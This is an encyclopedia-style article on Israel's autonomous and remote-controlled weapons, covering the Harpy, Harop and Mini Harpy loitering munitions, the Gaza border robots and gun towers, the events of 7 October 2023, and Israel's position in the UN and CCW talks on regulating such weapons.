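# Israel's autonomous and remote-controlled weapons, from the Harpy to the Smart Shooter turret

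## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the dispute over rules

Israel develops, exports and uses several weapons in which a machine performs part of an attack. The best known are the Harpy and the Harop, which are loitering munitions, uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. On the Gaza border, the Israeli military has used armed unmanned ground vehicles that run by remote control or on their own software. It also has remote weapon stations there, which are guns on powered mounts that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere. In 2022 it installed turrets from the Israeli company Smart Shooter in the West Bank, in the city of Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Armies call these less-lethal weapons, and they can injure and sometimes kill, although that is not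 their purpose.

Several of these weapons need a person to choose the target and fire, although news reports often call them autonomous, or "killer robots". Whether a weapon is autonomous matters because governments at the United Nations are arguing over which weapons new rules should cover. Israel is one of the states resisting binding rules.

### Five steps of an attack

An attack can be split into five steps. Detecting means noticing an object by eye, camera, radar or another sensor. Tracking means following the object as it moves. Selecting the target means choosing which object in view to attack. Deciding to fire means committing to use force against it, and timing the shot means choosing the moment of release so that the round hits. When a machine "decides" to fire, its program releases the weapon because the sensor readings meet conditions that people set beforehand.

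An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, defines the term in nearly the same way in *Killer Robots* (2024). The Harpy is the standard example. It carries an anti-radiation seeker, a sensor that homes in on radar signals, and once in the air it can attack a radar without anyone's approval.

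People still make decisions about such a weapon, but earlier and in general terms. The Jerusalem Post explained in *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* that an operator may set an area and the characteristics of a target. The weapon then attacks whatever fits, and the operator may not know until afterwards which particular object it hit.

Militaries and campaigners say a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous by the definition above, since the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. The operator of a remote-controlled gun sits somewhere else but selects the target and decides to fire, so every such gun has a human in the loop.

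| Step | Remote control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select the target | Person | Person, or machine proposes | Machine | Machine |
| Decide to fire | Person | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
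| Time the shot | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |

Most of the confusion over which weapons are autonomous comes from guns in which a computer times the shot. Many modern guns have a fire control system, meaning sensors and a computer that track a target and calculate where or when to shoot. A soldier can pick a target and hold down the trigger while the computer delays the shot until the aim lines up. In that case, a person has still selected the target and decided to fire. Whether the Hebron turret, which comes from a maker of such systems, counts as autonomous depends on whether a person or the machine makes those two decisions.

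Whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence does not determine whether it is autonomous. The Jerusalem Post points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and some AI-assisted weapons cannot authorise an attack. For example, a seeker can match radar signals without machine learning, while a remote-controlled gun may have image recognition in its camera and still depend entirely on its operator.

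### Software that recommends targets

Much of the recent argument about Israel and military AI concerns software that is not a weapon. Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") processes intelligence data and recommends targets to the Israeli military. Officers accept or reject each recommendation, and a separate crew carries out any strike. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also says that Habsora is not an autonomous weapon.

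Campaigners do see a connection between targeting software and autonomous weapons. In an August 2026 paper on launching treaty negotiations, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, another Israeli targeting program. An officer who quickly approves one machine recommendation after another, with little else to go on, may contribute almost no judgment, which leaves the human in the loop only in form. This is a real concern about how armies use data, but a treaty that regulates weapons would not automatically cover such software. Evidence about Habsora or Lavender also doesn't show what a Harpy or a turret can do without its operator.

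### The case for a treaty

The campaigners' central demand is meaningful human control, meaning that a person understands, decides on and can answer for each use of force. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because a soldier who presses a button to approve an attack two seconds after a prompt, with no view of the scene, is in the loop but doesn't understand the attack.

According to Human Rights Watch, most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. They would allow other autonomous weapons but regulate them to ensure meaningful human control. Campaigners call this the two-tier approach. It would not necessarily ban a weapon that attacks radars, but it would limit how an army could use one.

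One reason to single out weapons that target people is the risk of error. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians. A sensor can identify a radar by matching its signal against a library, but a person's status can depend on what they are doing and why. It can also change within seconds, as when a fighter surrenders and can no longer lawfully be attacked. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of an algorithm that classifies an innocent movement as a threat. If the weapon then kills the person, it is hard to say who should be held responsible: the commander who authorised the deployment, the soldier who configured the mission, or the company that wrote the software.

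The other part of the answer applies even when the weapon makes no error. Stop Killer Robots uses "digital dehumanisation" to mean the reduction of people to data that machines act on. On this view, killing a person because sensor readings fit a profile wrongs that person even if the profile is accurate. Better sensors would weaken the argument from error but not this one. People who think only the outcome of an attack matters will find it unpersuasive, and this difference explains much of the disagreement about a ban.

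Defenders of the technology argue that autonomous weapons could respond faster than people, make fewer mistakes and keep soldiers out of danger. Human Rights Watch accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but says that armies have so far used them in limited places and for limited periods, and that newer technology is removing those limits. It also fears an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war.

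### Israel's position

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. Israel replied in 2024 with a two-page submission that makes the case against new rules.

Israel's main legal claim is that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons and provides a sufficient framework for any future use of them in armed conflict. The campaigners accept that the law applies but say it leaves too much open, above all who is responsible. Human Rights Watch adds that the talks have neglected ethics and international human rights law. Human rights law matters here because it governs policing as well as war, and Israel's claim covers only armed conflict.

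Israel then challenges the campaigners' key term, "human control". It separates the primary rules of humanitarian law, such as prohibitions on particular weapons and the rules on targeting, from concepts like control, predictability and reliability. It says that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" over weapons, and that such control "is not an end in and of itself", though it may be one of several things that help an army comply with the law in some circumstances. This description of present law does little to weaken the campaign, which wants a treaty because the requirement is missing. Israel also says that prohibitions framed in terms of such concepts would be "problematic on many legal and practical levels", but it does not specify the problems. Stop Killer Robots replies that states have already found common ground on enough elements of meaningful human control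 to start negotiating.

Israel's argument about context is stronger. It objects to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities alone, without considering where an army intends to use it and how much human input the process involves. A munition that attacks any emitting radar, for example, poses different risks over open sea than over a city. The two-tier approach accepts much of this, since its regulations would govern how armies use most autonomous weapons. The remaining dispute is over whether any kind of weapon is unacceptable in every context, as the campaigners say weapons that target people are.

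Israel also says in its submission that these weapons may serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations" and help armies comply with the law, but it gives no examples or data. Critics doubt that a machine can interpret a complicated battlefield well enough, and the objection based on digital dehumanisation would apply even if it could.

Israel's preferred forum for talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It values the military, legal and technical expertise there and the rule that decisions require consensus. It warns that separate initiatives risk duplication and fragmented rules. The campaigners regard the consensus rule as the main reason the talks have failed. The talks began in May 2014, and Human Rights Watch says a handful of military powers have repeatedly used the rule to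 block negotiations on a binding treaty. The group prefers the General Assembly, where every UN member can take part and no state has a veto.

In its submission, Israel insists that the talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, rather than autonomous weapon systems in general. Human Rights Watch's definition refers to applying force and does not mention death. If the rules covered only lethal weapons, a government could argue that they don't apply to a turret firing sponge-tipped bullets, no matter how much of the attack the machine performs.

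### Israel's votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons do not bind states, but the recorded votes show how Israel's stance has hardened. The Assembly passed its first such resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and Israel, China, Iran and Türkiye were among the 11 states that abstained. Israel abstained again on 2 December 2024, when the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states also abstained, while the United States voted in favour. The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum for discussing these weapons, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Israel did not vote against the resolution, even though the forum was close to the kind of parallel initiative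 it had warned about.

Israel voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Russia and the United States also opposed it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The UN summary contains no explanation from Israel. One possible reason is that the resolution called on CCW members to complete their draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", while Israel had endorsed a mandate that left the nature of any agreement open. It is at least as plausible that Israel was aligning itself with the United States, which moved from yes to no in the same year. At the same meeting, both countries also voted against a resolution on military AI and another demanding human control over nuclear command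 systems.

Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported a further resolution in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The total does not show whether Israel opposed the text again or went back to abstaining.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Meanwhile the CCW, Israel's preferred forum, was approaching a deadline. In 2023 its members had told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that covers anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such countries in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*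 (2026).

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

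A CCW review conference in Geneva that November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a new protocol, an addition to the convention that would bind the states that joined it. They wanted it within a year, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged governments to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

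The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it will be legally binding, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

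Israel was among the states that opposed a commitment to binding rules. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, lists it with the United States and Russia, and Kommersant writes that these three and several others considered the demands premature and excessive. Israel's own influence on the result is harder to establish. Reuters attributes the weakened outcome mainly to Russia, which also raised procedural objections during the talks. The consensus rule still applies for the next two years of work, so Israel, like any other member, can still block a binding text.

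## The Harpy and Harop loitering munitions

The state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy and reportedly first tested it in 1989, 25 years before UN talks on autonomous weapons began. The Harpy attacks the ground radars that air defence crews use to find aircraft and guide missiles. IAI later built the Harop, which has a camera and a human operator, and the Mini Harpy, which can attack with or without an operator's approval.

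### Origins and buyers

Accounts of the Harpy's origin differ. In one, the South African company Kentron sold IAI the designs for its ARD-10 loitering drone in the late 1980s, and IAI developed the Harpy from them. METIS's *Harpy*, an entry in a weapons database, traces the weapon to the Dornier DAR, a West German anti-radar drone of the mid-1980s that never entered service.

IAI claims "over 40 Years of field operational experience" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). Taken literally, this means the Harpy was in use by 1985, before its reported first test and the South African sale. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) dates its development to the 1980s and 1990s, so 1985 looks too early. IAI may be counting its experience with uncrewed aircraft in general.

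Exports are better documented. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's register of arms deals, *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, lists 100 Harpys for South Korea, about 108 for Turkey, about 50 for China and about 40 for India, all delivered between 1998 and 2004. Turkey probably paid $76 million, or roughly $700,000 per drone if the price covered nothing else. A battery consists of three trucks with 18 launchers each, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, so Turkey's order would fill two.

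Bode and Watts add Chile as a suspected buyer. The total sold is probably much higher by now. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, as saying that the Harpy and Harop together had sold "thousands of units in Israel and abroad". In October 2021 IAI agreed to develop a loitering munition with Korea Aerospace Industries, according to Shephard's *IAI and KAI to jointly develop loitering munitions* (2021). Other countries have copied the design without IAI's agreement. METIS describes the Harpy as the basis for Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone.

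### The dispute over China's Harpys

The sale to China led to a crisis between Israel and the United States in 2004–05. The date of the sale is uncertain. Flight International, an aviation magazine, cited US sources who dated it to 1994, while SIPRI estimates that China ordered the drones in 1998. The Washington Times (2005) cited a Pentagon report that dated the sale to 2001. China may have bought Harpys more than once, since Flight International also reported a new $100 million deal in November 2002.

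The Washington Times reported that American defence officials spotted the drones in 2003, during large Chinese exercises opposite Taiwan. China then sent some of them back to Israel for work, and Washington demanded that Israel keep them. Israeli officials called the work maintenance. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) recounts that American officials called it an upgrade and accused Israel's defence ministry of deceiving them. FlightGlobal reported that American officials also argued that the upgrade used technology the US had shared with Israel. The original Harpy contained no American-made subsystems, but the parts added in the upgrade may have included some.

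The difference between maintenance and an upgrade mattered because the original Harpy homes in on a radar's signal, so a crew can protect its radar by switching it off. US officials feared that new sensors would let China's drones find radars that were not transmitting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. The improved Harpy that Flight International described in January 2005 had a camera as well as a radar seeker, and a data link that let ground forces assign drones to chosen targets. Those changes would have given people more control over each attack and made the weapon more dangerous to Taiwan and to US forces.

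The Pentagon restricted technology transfers to Israel and suspended the country's participation in the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) reports that by late May the two governments had reached a compromise that ruled out the upgrade. Israel returned the drones to China without upgrading them, according to *The Harpy*, an entry in DIMSE's database of Israeli arms exports. On 16 August 2005 the two defence ministries announced an understanding on future sales. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* that the understanding gave the United States no veto. In practice it came close to one, at least for China, as Evron reports that certain exports there needed US approval and that deals sometimes collapsed while Israeli companies waited for it.

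Israel also changed its arms export rules. Until 2006 the same defence ministry unit licensed and promoted arms exports. The ministry then gave licensing to a separate directorate, and a 2007 law gave the foreign ministry a formal role in licensing decisions. Evron and the Arms Control Association record American complaints about Taiwan, US forces and shared technology, but none about a machine that selects its own targets.

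### A Harpy attack from launch to impact

IAI advertises that an army can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The crew needs to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. In the battery's control centre, the crew programs a route and patrol area into each drone and tests its seeker against a simulated radar signal. A rocket then boosts the drone out of its canister, and a small propeller engine takes over.

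Defense Update describes the "fire and forget" version, which needs no contact with its crew after launch. The drone flies to its patrol area and circles while its anti-radiation seeker searches for radar signals. When it picks one up, its computer compares the signal with a stored library of hostile radars and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone homes in on the source in a near-vertical dive, and its 32 kg warhead explodes just above the antenna. A drone that finds no radar destroys itself over an area the crew chose beforehand.

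The last human decision in this sequence is the launch, after which the drone can fly a long way. The original Harpy has a published top speed of 185 km/h and can stay in the air for six hours, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2005), so it could travel at most 1,110 km. The real figure is lower because a loitering drone doesn't fly at full speed. StrategyPage puts the distance it can travel at 500 km, an average of about 83 km/h over six hours. IAI now advertises nine hours, according to Bode and Watts, which would raise the maximum distance to 1,665 km at the older model's top speed.

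A Harpy flies much of that distance in circles over its patrol area, so these numbers don't mean that it can hit a radar 1,000 km away. They do show that hours can pass between the human decision to attack and the explosion. A Harpy flying at top speed to a patrol area 200 km away would arrive after about 65 minutes and could then search for almost five hours more. After the launch crew approved the attack, a truck-mounted radar would have time to drive from open country into a town.

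### The Harop and the Mini Harpy

IAI began developing the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in India in 2009. Like the Harpy, it flies itself to a holding area and circles there, but it carries a day and infrared camera and sends video to an operator through a two-way data link. The operator directs one of the waiting drones to the target area, picks a target from the video and starts the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives on it. The operator can still break off the attack and try again with the same drone.

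IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025) lists both "Autonomous platform operation" and "Man-in-the-loop attack". These are compatible because the first refers to flying and the second to using force. News reports that call the Harop autonomous often don't distinguish between the two.

Under this arrangement the operator can call off the attack even during the final dive, if the data link works. A vertical dive from the Harop's published ceiling of 4,600 metres, at its top speed of 417 km/h, would take about 40 seconds. According to the brochure, the Harop is also immune to jamming of satellite navigation. That helps the drone find its way, but an enemy could still cut the operator off from the attack by jamming the data link.

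The Mini Harpy combines both sensors. IAI offers it with a "man in the loop" or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option", so whether it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on how it is operated. In its brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), the company also advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". This is much broader than homing in on radars, since many military vehicles and all people emit no radar signal. IAI doesn't specify in the brochure which targets the weapon can attack without an operator. With a speed of 200 knots (370 km/h) and an endurance of one hour, the Mini Harpy could fly at most 370 km after launch.

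| | Harpy, fire-and-forget version | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Anti-radiation seeker | Day and infrared camera | Both |
| Who selects the target | Machine | Operator | Operator or machine |
| Last human decision | Launch | During the dive | Depends on the mode |
| Published endurance | 6 to 9 hours | 6 hours | 1 to 2 hours |
| Warhead | 32 kg | 16 to 23 kg | 7 to 8 kg |

If an air defence crew notices the attack and switches off its radar, a diving Harpy loses the signal and can break off and resume circling. The radar survives but is useless while it stays off. If the crew turns it on again an hour later, the Harpy can attack again without human approval. A Harop operator can still see the switched-off radar on the video and hit it.

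If a radar is transmitting from beside a hospital, its signal is the same as it would be in an empty field, so the Harpy dives. The attacker can prevent this only by keeping the hospital's surroundings out of the patrol area, which requires planners to know about the hospital. The law of armed conflict doesn't forbid every attack on a radar near a hospital, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. With a Harpy, commanders have to make that judgment before launch, for the whole area and the entire search. A Harop operator can make it for a specific radar just before the strike, and can wait or call off the dive if they recognise the building as a hospital.

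### Is the Harpy an autonomous weapon?

The fire-and-forget version of the Harpy is an autonomous weapon because it selects the individual radar and attacks it. IAI calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system." That description is weak evidence by itself, since IAI sells the weapon, but independent accounts of how the Harpy works support it.

The Harpy and homing missiles both steer themselves to a target, but homing missiles have far less time and space in which to search. Bode and Watts take this comparison from *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, to answer the objection that the drone only carries out its launch crew's decision to destroy any enemy radar in the area. Someone who fires a homing missile usually has a particular target in mind, while a Harpy crew may not know whether there is a radar in the area at all.

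Citing the Red Cross, Bode and Watts write that it remains unclear whether forces have fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode, and they could not verify when armies use autonomous or manual modes. One reason for the doubt is that IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s that lets an operator choose the target by assigning the drone to a specific radar.

A Harpy without a link has no manual mode of attack, so any attack it made would have been autonomous. The open question is whether anyone has fired one in combat. IAI's brochure claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy but names no war, and IAI uses the same phrase for the Harop. The public evidence is therefore much stronger on what the Harpy can do than on how armies have used it.

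### How much control an operator has

The harder question about the Harop and similar weapons is how meaningful the operator's approval is. To study this, Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, used public sources to catalogue the automated functions of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. They then examined how armies had used such weapons in Libya, the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and Ukraine.

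Manufacturers present most of these weapons as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts accept that such weapons are not clearly autonomous but argue that the operator's control can become "more nominal than meaningful". An operator under fire may have only seconds to judge a target that the software has already marked. Earlier research on automation has found that people in such positions tend to trust the machine too readily. Some munitions appear to have a dormant ability to attack without approval, which an army might be tempted to use if the enemy jammed the link to the operator.

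The catalogue also shows that the technology has moved beyond hunting radars. Of the 24 munitions, 14 could target people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities. The operator's judgment matters more when the target is a person, because a person's status, unlike a radar's, can change within seconds.

The study relies heavily on manufacturers' publicity and press reports, and Bode and Watts say that gaps in the public data prevent firm conclusions about the quality of human control. They did not observe operators or measure how often operators reject a target. The 24 weapons are a selection, so the proportions don't describe all loitering munitions. Bode and Watts also favour a binding treaty and published the study with Article 36, an organisation that advocates one. They make a good case that human control can become nominal, but they don't establish how often it does.

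Their concern also applies less to the Harop, as IAI describes it, than to weapons whose software proposes targets. A Harop operator has to find the target in the video before attacking, which takes more judgment than accepting a suggestion. A poor picture or a hurried operator could still lead to a mistake.

### The combat record

The documented attacks involve the Harop, which has an operator. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, and Armenian media reported its use by 6 April. Azerbaijan used it again in the 2020 war over the same territory. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Azerbaijan's president, praised the weapon's effectiveness that October, a few days into the fighting, but praise from one side's government does not show how many Harops hit their targets.

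The best evidence about the mode of attack in that war is indirect. Bode and Watts quote an article on drones over Nagorno-Karabakh that describes the Harop as "manually targeted through an electro-optical sensor". The description agrees with IAI's account of the weapon, but it is general and does not show who selected the target in any particular strike.

Israel has used the Harop in Syria. Reports credited it with destroying a Syrian SA-22, a Russian-made air defence vehicle, on 10 May 2018, though one report said the vehicle was unarmed at the time. On 9 December 2024 the Israeli navy reportedly used Harops in an attack on Syrian naval ports.

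India has one of the largest known Harop fleets. It had about 110 of the drones by February 2019, when it decided to buy another 54. During its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India sent Harops and other drones against military installations in cities including Karachi, Lahore and Rawalpindi. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed most of them, and its security sources said 77 Indian drones had been shot down by 9 May. There is no reliable count of the drones India launched, so that figure doesn't show how many reached their targets.

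## Armed robots and remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border

On the Gaza border, Israel has automated the driving of vehicles far more than the firing of guns. The army began testing self-driving patrol vehicles in 2008, and it has machine guns on towers along the fence. In the best-documented shootings, a soldier in a control room fired the gun.

### The Guardium

IAI and Elbit Systems, another large Israeli arms company, built the Guardium through a joint venture called G-Nius. It is an unmanned ground vehicle on an off-road buggy chassis, and it can patrol by itself or under a command centre's control. Its job near the fence was to hold back suspicious people until soldiers arrived, or to use "various forceful means", according to Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*.

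A small group of combat engineers started with a one-year trial. "It broke down constantly, and often needed to be rescued," a sergeant recalled in Rees's *Guardium UGV Proves Reliability to Support IDF Patrols* (2012). Rescuing the vehicle presumably meant sending soldiers to the stretch of border it was supposed to keep them away from.

Rees reported that the Guardium had gradually entered everyday service by 2012. But when IAI and Elbit closed G-Nius in 2016, the army was still running G-Nius vehicles as a pilot programme, which Elbit continued to support on the northern and southern borders. The defence ministry had spent more than 250 million shekels ($66 million) on research and development, and G-Nius had found no foreign buyers, according to Defense News' *G-Nius Folds From Low Interest in Unmanned Ground Systems*. In 2009 the ministry had also ordered a heavier vehicle, the Nahshon,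 as the first of a class of fully autonomous combat vehicles, but it stayed at the prototype stage.

### The gun towers

Towers stand every few hundred yards along the Gaza border fence and outside important bases. Soldiers call them Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "Sees-Fires". Each carries a remote weapon station with a .50-calibre machine gun and sensors. When the sensors raise an alert, soldiers can fire the gun by remote control, according to *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation by PBS and The Washington Post. The machine helps detect targets, while the operator selects the target and decides whether to fire.

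Rotem Horowitz, a former soldier who watched the camera feeds for two years, told the investigators that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they acted. If someone only came close to the fence, the operators usually fired near the person as a warning. They could therefore use the same gun to warn or to kill, depending on how they interpreted the video.

### The Jaguar

The army announced the Jaguar in April 2021, after about 18 months of development with IAI. It is a six-wheeled electric vehicle weighing 1.5 tons, with a 7.62 mm machine gun and a loudspeaker. By September 2021 it was patrolling the Gaza border.

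| Function | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Planning the mission | Surveillance teams, under a commander |
| Working out a route and driving to a set point | Vehicle |
| Spotting and avoiding obstacles | Vehicle |
| Recharging | Vehicle, after a simple command |
| Keeping the gun on a moving target | Gun mount |
| Selecting the target and deciding to fire | Operator, though one report describes an automatic mode |

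*'Jaguar'* (2021), the IDF's public introduction to the robot, calls it "semi-autonomous" because it can drive itself while observers and commanders keep "full operational control". The term describes how the Jaguar drives, just as "autonomous" describes how the Harop flies, and does not specify who decides to fire.

In ordinary use, the Jaguar's operator decides whether to fire. According to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021), the operator uses a "touch and fire" screen, and the mount then corrects the aim and follows the target. A soldier said in an army video that a person in the control room always handles threats.

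Arie Egozi, a defence journalist quoted in The National Interest, gave a conflicting account, writing that "pre-programmed scenarios" let the vehicle fire autonomously "where necessary". If Egozi is right, the Jaguar is an autonomous weapon in that mode, and its targets could include people. The army's phrase "full operational control" doesn't rule this out, because commanders might use it for a mode they can switch on and off. But this is a single report, and no Jaguar is known to have fired without an operator.

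The army argues that the Jaguar exposes fewer soldiers to attack. Palestinian militants have often fired anti-tank missiles, sniper rifles and mortars at troops guarding the fence. The National Interest reported that the Jaguars would supposedly let the army guard the barrier with one battalion fewer. The Jerusalem Post added that the electric motor gives off little heat, which makes the vehicle harder to spot. The army's argument is plausible, but the army gave no casualty figures in its announcement to support it.

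### IAI's larger robot and its critics

On 13 September 2021 IAI unveiled an armed four-wheel-drive robot, the REX MKII. It can carry two machine guns, bring supplies to troops and take wounded soldiers out of battle. An operator controls it from a tablet, but it can also move and carry out surveillance autonomously. IAI offered it for sale at a London arms fair that week, while the army was using the smaller Jaguar on the border.

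Rani Avni, a deputy division head at IAI, said the company could make the weapon autonomous as well, but IAI was not offering this to customers. Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* quotes Avni's reason: "The maturity of the system or the user is not there yet."

That gives some weight to critics' fear that such robots will eventually make lethal decisions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told reporters that machines cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, or judge how much harm an attack may do to civilians nearby. On the Gaza border, protesters, labourers looking for work and armed militants have all approached the fence, and from a distance they may look alike. A gun programmed to fire at anyone who came close would hit people whom Horowitz's colleagues were only supposed to warn.

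The critics, however, were describing a possible future. There is no public evidence that the Guardium, the towers or the Jaguar had selected and shot a person without an operator, though wrongful shootings could still happen with one.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas began firing thousands of rockets from Gaza, which drove many Israeli soldiers into shelters. Snipers shot at the border cameras. Using Hamas's own pictures, INSS (2023), an Israeli security institute, described small drones dropping explosives on towers and remote-controlled guns, and others landing on the generators that powered communications towers. Ten minutes later, fighters were coming through the barrier.

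The army later counted 114 openings in the fence and 57 drones, according to Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. The border is about 65 km long, so there was one opening every 570 metres on average. Drones of the kind Hamas used sold for as little as $6,500, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. At that price, all 57 would have cost about $370,000, compared with roughly $1 billion for the barrier.

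It is less clear how many guns the attackers disabled. Early accounts from Israeli officials in The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* suggested that the border defences had collapsed at once. PBS verified videos of attacks on at least two of the gun towers, including one near Kfar Aza that drones hit twice, but could not tell from the footage how much damage the attacks did.

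Some of the guns did work. Video from a tower near Kissufim shows it firing on a group of Hamas fighters as they approached the fence. At another border town, one operator killed at least ten attackers, according to an army investigation reported by Ynetnews. Near the Yiftach base, a lookout used a remote-controlled heavy machine gun to kill attackers who were fleeing towards Gaza in a stolen Humvee, according to Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists*. Shir Eilat, the lookouts' officer at the Nahal Oz base, died in the attack. In Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah's *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (2024), an oral history based on dozens of interviews, a lookout says that Eilat killed several attackers before her system stopped working.

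A remote-controlled gun needs a camera, power, a communication link and an operator, and losing any of them can stop it from firing. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the army's fence administration, told PBS that the whole area depended on a single control system, which Hamas cut. Even where the link still worked, there could be too few operators for the guns. At the town where one operator killed at least ten attackers, only one control station was working for four heavy machine guns, so the operator had to choose between them.

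Remote control had taken the operators off the fence, but they were still within reach of the attackers. Army investigators found that the Nahal Oz control room was visible from Gaza and that Hamas had gathered a lot of information about it, according to Israel National News. A first group of 65 fighters raided the base at 6:30. Attackers later took seven lookouts to Gaza and set fire to the base, and 15 soldiers died in the fire, the outlet reported.

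The attack also exposed a weakness in the army's argument for replacing patrols. When the guns and cameras failed, too few soldiers were nearby to take over. The army's own investigators concluded, in findings that Ynetnews published, that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops along the border. The technology was only part of the failure. The army had also moved troops to the West Bank, and it admitted in a February 2025 summary of its inquiry that it had not imagined an attack on this scale, DW reported.

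Guns that fired by themselves would have solved only some of these problems. They could have kept shooting after Hamas cut the link or overran the control room, but they would still have needed working sensors, and a drone's explosives would still have wrecked them. They would also have had to tell attackers from Israeli soldiers and fleeing residents. Tirza said helicopter crews held their fire that morning because nobody on the ground could show them where each side's forces were. Software trained to recognise vehicles could, for example, have classed the Humvee at Yiftach as Israeli.

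There is no reliable public account of whether any Jaguar was on patrol that day, fired its gun or was captured by Hamas. PBS and The Times of Israel describe attacks on cameras, towers and fixed guns but do not mention the robot.

### Ground robots since the attack

In the war that followed, the army used many more ground robots in Gaza, largely by remote control. By August 2024 its engineers were sending remote-controlled armoured bulldozers, called Pandas, ahead of troops to absorb fire and uncover explosives, according to CTech's *Robots of war*. The army was also running a few old M113 armoured personnel carriers without crews, mainly to deliver supplies. IAI confirmed that the army had used the company's unmanned ground systems, according to Lappin's *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*.

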